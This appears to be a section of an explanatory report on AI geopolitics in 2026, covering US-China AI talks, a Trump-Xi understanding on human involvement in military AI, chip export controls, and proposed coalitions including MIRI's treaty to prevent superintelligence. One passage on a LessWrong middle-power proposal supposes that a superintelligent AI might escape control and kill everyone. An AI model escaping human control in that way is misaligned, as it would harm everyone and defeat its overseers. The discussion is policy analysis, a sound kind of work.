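In May 2026 the United States and China agreed to start new talks on AI safety, even as they competed over chips. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials valued the talks for what they might reveal about China's advances and vulnerabilities. A government can therefore have reasons to talk to a rival even if it doesn't regard AI as a common enemy. In September the two governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

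Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying they had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision an AI makes. He also described the agreement more narrowly, as a rule that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this would work.

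Xi and Trump still differ over wider rules for AI. Xi called in Shenzhen for the U.S. and China to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent abroad. Bessent argued that American laboratories needed to keep their lead to defend against dangerous Chinese models. This is the clearest case here of a government excluding another to keep an advantage. It differs from Riker's account because the United States isn't expelling a surplus partner from a coalition that has already won. The incident channel, by contrast, could help both countries without making either less competitive. Trump and Xi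 expect to meet again in Miami in December, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

### Proposed coalitions

Some proposals would unite countries to share AI's benefits. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* suggests that "bridge powers" develop AI together, as European countries did with aircraft at Airbus. The members would have a reason to exclude the two leading countries, since they would gain independence from them. They would have little reason to exclude other bridge powers, because a small group could afford so little. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* notes that five American companies alone expect to invest more than $700 billion in capital in 2026, and that no coalition of middle powers could spend nearly as much.

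In a proposal that eva b presented on the forum LessWrong, middle powers would prevent anyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence. The AI might escape control and kill everyone, or it might obey a superpower, which would then no longer need to respect the middle powers' sovereignty. The coalition would therefore be opposing other people as well as AI.

The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population. The European Union and India together would roughly meet both conditions. Trade restrictions would then make staying out more costly as more countries joined, much like the penalties in the treaty model.

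Critics replied that the United States could press individual members to leave, and that a superpower expecting to build superintelligence within a few years would accept heavy economic losses. Supporters answered that the agreement also recognises a right of self-defence, which could justify stronger measures. A superpower might stay out to keep the gains for itself, or because it thought it could control the AI.

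The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, wants the United States and China to lead the coalition instead. MIRI's plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have members limit the computation used to train AI, ban research that leads towards superintelligence, and track AI chips to check that others comply. The plan relies on verification because its members wouldn't trust one another. Improvements in AI methods could make the computation limits less effective.

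MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares this agreement to the defensive alliances former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. The comparison assumes that governments agree about the threat. Wartime allies could see the enemy's army, but governments today disagree about whether superintelligence would be hostile and how soon anyone could build it. A government that doubts the danger may see the agreement only as a burden, even if it would join once convinced.

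*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, cites the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties, as a precedent. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons, yet the treaty has lasted more than half a century. A ban on superintelligence might fail with fewer holdouts. If one country with enough chips could build a dangerous system alone, the ban would work only if every such country complied, however many others had signed.
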